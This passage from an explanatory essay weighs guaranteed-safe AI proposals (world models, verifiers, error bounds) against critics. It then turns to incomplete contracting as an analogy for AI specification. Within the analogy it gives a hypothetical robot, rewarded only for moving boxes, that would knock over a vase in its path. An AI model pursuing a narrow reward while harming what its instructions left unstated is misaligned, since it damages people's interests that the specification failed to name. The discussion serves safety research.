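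Dickson thinks biology is much harder to model. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone, he argues, researchers would have to simulate years of activity in the virus and the person's whole body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about that person's body to start from. By 2024, Google researchers had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data.

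A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that the proposal was to answer narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make certain pathogens. The paper by Dalrymple and colleagues includes this narrow version in its list of near-term examples, but a longer example describes a broader one, a machine that rejects any sequence that could help to produce pathogens or toxic chemicals. Dickson's objection is strong against the broad version and much weaker against the narrow one. A synthesiser that rejects every sequence resembling a listed pathogen doesn't need a model of the human body. Its specification would be both too strong and too weak, because it would reject some harmless sequences and accept a dangerous one unlike anything on the list. It could still prevent some of the worst known cases.

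The two sides also disagree about what a guarantee means. Dickson takes the proposal to promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the safety specification can itself include probabilities of harm, and that the approach doesn't depend on a rate of zero. The paper supports this reading, but the probabilities are only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved for all n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per step and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is only 37%. Raising it to 99% would require an error rate of about 1 in 100,000, which someone would have to establish by observing the world.

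For this reason, Hatfield-Dodds thinks a world model only shifts the problem to convincing people that the model matches reality. He would rather developers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Making assumptions explicit helps more when someone can test them, as engineers can measure how far a lift coasts after its motor stops.

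People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could list everything a person might do, without predicting what they will do, and that the verifier could require safety in every case. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the approach, asked how anyone could do this for human psychology, which an AI system might learn to exploit. The list must include everything people really do, but if it is too broad, no useful system can pass. For example, if the model allows other drivers to swerve into a car at any moment, the car is provably not at fault for a moving collision only if it stays parked.

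Engineers don't need a perfect model to make something much safer. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This supports their approach for systems whose surroundings engineers understand as well as those of bridges. Engineers don't yet have that understanding for chatbots that influence people's beliefs, and Dickson points out that people don't even agree on what counts as misinformation.

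### How contracts cope with gaps

Contracts between people are also incomplete, and people rely on them every day. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

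The people who write contracts can't foresee every case, and covering an unlikely one may cost more than it is worth. Sometimes they leave a gap deliberately because they expect that they or a court will know more later. Leaving something out can also prevent harm. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may neglect whatever the tests don't measure, so a fixed salary can work better.

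Courts and social norms fill many of the gaps in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. The contract doesn't mention vases, but when one is in her way she walks round it because she knows she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

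Adding "don't break vases" to the robot's instructions would not be enough. The boxes might contain equipment that doctors urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase, or the vase might be sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need to learn, as people do, how a community would judge an action, because nobody can write down all of the community's norms.

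The best argument for a short specification is that its author can leave most things unsaid if whoever fills the gaps knows what users would consider reasonable. Language models have improved greatly since 2018 and can now guess many unstated requirements, for example that an app should not delete a user's files without asking.

But a contract has protections that a request to a language model usually lacks. Both sides can anticipate roughly how a court would fill a gap, and the court is neutral. A user often doesn't find out that the model has filled a gap, let alone how. Courts also tend to act after the harm, by making someone pay for it. Payment can make up for rotten peas or a refused refund, but not for a death. The contract analogy therefore supports short specifications mainly where people can reverse a failure or compensate for it.

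Economists have also studied who should make the decisions that a contract leaves open. In the models that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, two parties do best together if control goes to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect their joint result. A shop could apply this to refunds by having the program pass unclear cases to its staff. That would not have helped with the kettle, because the program's rule gave a definite answer and nothing marked the case as unclear. To correct mistakes like that one, the shop would also have to let customers challenge a refusal and let staff overrule the program.
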